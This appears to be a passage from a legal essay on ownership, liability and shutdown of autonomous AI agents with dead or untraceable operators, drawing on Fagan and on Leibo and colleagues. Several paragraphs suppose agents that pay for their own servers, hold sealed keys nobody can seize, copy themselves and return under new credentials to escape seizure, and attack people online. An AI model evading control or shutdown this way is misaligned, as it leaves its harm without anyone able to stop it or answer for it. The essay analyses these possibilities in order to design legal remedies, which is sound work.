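Fagan asks who should own an agent, whether or not anyone has died. He would generally give a traceable agent to its creator, even if another program produced it without being told to. In his example, a company called Parent, Inc. has a program that searches for gaps between patents, and the program sets up its own business. He would give the business to Parent because Parent would otherwise have less reason to invest in the program. Strict liability could also make Parent responsible for the harm the program does.

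This reasoning works while Parent exists. If the creator is a person who has died, it would presumably make her estate the agent's legal owner, but the estate might not know about the agent, and nobody would be able to stop it.

Fagan applies the law of lost and mislaid property to untraceable agents. A wallet left in a restaurant is mislaid, so the restaurant must hold it for the owner, but someone who finds a loose twenty-dollar bill on the floor can usually keep it. Fagan compares an untraceable agent to the loose bill. He reasons that the agent's creator cannot easily return for it, so the first person to take control of it should own it. He also cites escaped wild animals, which remain their captor's property only if she recaptures them soon.

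But an operator may still control an agent that outsiders cannot trace to them. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous but could still delete the agent's server. Under a first-possession rule, a stranger who broke into that server might have become the agent's owner while the operator was still sending it messages. The wallet is the better comparison for such an agent, because somebody may well come back for it.

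Fagan's answer also depends on where the agent runs. He would give an untraceable agent on a company's private server to the company, which can switch off the machine or remove its drives. He thinks a cloud provider has no such claim to an agent on its servers, because it only rents out space and does not control the agent. He makes an exception for a malicious agent if the provider can easily isolate or delete it. A host could probably isolate or delete an ordinary OpenClaw agent on a rented server just as easily.

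Taking control of an agent may cost more than the agent is worth, so Fagan proposes bounties from governments or charities. To use invented figures, suppose only one specialist tries, and she would have to spend $50,000 to capture an agent worth $20,000 to her. A bounty of slightly more than $30,000 would make the attempt worthwhile. The public would gain if the capture prevented harm greater than $30,000 plus the cost of running the scheme. If several specialists compete, the losers' work is wasted, a problem Fagan recognizes in any race for property. Lawmakers would also have to permit the captures, since breaking into cloud accounts is now illegal.

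Sealed keys are a more serious obstacle. Fagan would use decrypted access to show who has taken possession, but nobody can meet that test if the key cannot be extracted. He rejects automatic government ownership for a similar reason. The state gains no control until somebody secures the agent, and its claim might discourage others from trying. The objection applies equally to custodial escheat, because a state cannot keep an agent safe for its owner without first gaining control of the agent.

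### Treating an agent like a ship

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and harms somebody years after its owner's death. They point out that requiring every agent to have a responsible owner or guardian fails if that person dies or cannot be identified. They would instead let courts hold the agent itself responsible.

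Maritime law already does this with ships, whose owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship, and if no owner appears to defend it and pay the claim, the court can have it sold. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues treat legal personhood as a set of rights and duties that society can divide up, so an agent could be sued without having the right to vote.

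Arresting a ship also pressures any owner to come forward or risk losing it. Arresting an agent could therefore help show whether it has an operator, much as GitHub's interruptions prompted developers to come forward. But authorities can hold a ship in port, while a court cannot take money from a wallet if only the program has the key. Leibo and colleagues suggest seizing an agent's capital or restricting its network access, but acknowledge that the agent might copy itself and return with new credentials, as some businesses close and reopen under another name to escape their debts.

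The most practical suggestion from Leibo and colleagues is that agents should have registered capital or insurance to cover the harm they cause. They take the idea from Roman law, which let a slave owner set aside a fund for a slave's business dealings and then limited the owner's liability to the value of the fund. An operator could pay a deposit while she was alive, and the money would still be there after her death. The cap is a weakness because if an agent with a $10,000 deposit caused $25,000 of damage, the victim would still be $15,000 short.

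### Custody, a new owner or shutdown

None of these works describes an existing procedure for an agent without an operator, and unclaimed property law offers one only by analogy. If a careful search finds no operator, somebody could keep the agent in case the operator returns, give it to a new owner or shut it down. Which of these is possible depends mainly on whether anybody controls the agent's machine and keys.

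| | Custody | New owner | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on an ordinary rented server | Host pauses it and keeps the files | Host could hand over the files, if the law allowed it | Host deletes it |
| Self-funding agent with a sealed key | Nobody can take custody | Nobody can take control | Sellers and platforms can refuse to deal with it |
| Operator returns | She gets the agent back | She has lost it, or must claim its value | She has lost it unless a copy survives |
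| Who should answer for later harm | The custodian, if it lets the agent run | The new owner | Nobody, if every copy has stopped |

If an agent runs on a rented server, the host should normally start by pausing it, which is easy to reverse. If the host took custody but left the agent running, it could direct or stop the agent at any time. That would in effect make the host the operator, and it should be responsible for what the agent did.

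Giving an agent a new owner makes more sense when other people depend on it. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that people trust to settle disputes and that keeps working after its owner dies. A new owner could maintain it and receive complaints. Transferring an agent that had been attacking people online could be dangerous, because the person who most wants it might want to use it for more attacks.

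Neither option is available for a self-funding agent with a sealed key. The uniform act relies on a holder that can deliver the property to the state, and here no business has the key. Businesses can still refuse to deal with the agent. Hu and Fangting suggest that stablecoin issuers could freeze its funds and websites could stop listing its tokens. Computing sellers could also turn it away, but this would work only if most of them did, since the agent might find others. If these refusals succeeded, the agent would stop for lack of money or computing. Either a returning operator or a stranger could then revive it by sending funds.

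Company law has a comparable rule for businesses that lose all their owners. Fagan notes that under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. This applies even if the company trades every day, because the test is whether it has members. New York's version, however, allows 180 days or whatever period the company's agreement provides, so a founder who wanted an AI agent to run the company after her death might try to set a very long one.

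Until somebody takes over the agent or stops it, a person it harms has few sources of compensation. If the operator is known to have died, the victim can claim against her estate. If nobody can identify the operator, a deposit would help, but only if somebody had required one. Otherwise the victim would probably bear the loss.

A formal finding that the agent has no operator could help the victim. Fagan notes that hosts are generally liable if they knowingly facilitate illegal activity. A host that kept renting the agent a server after receiving the finding and evidence that the agent was breaking the law would find it harder to claim ignorance.
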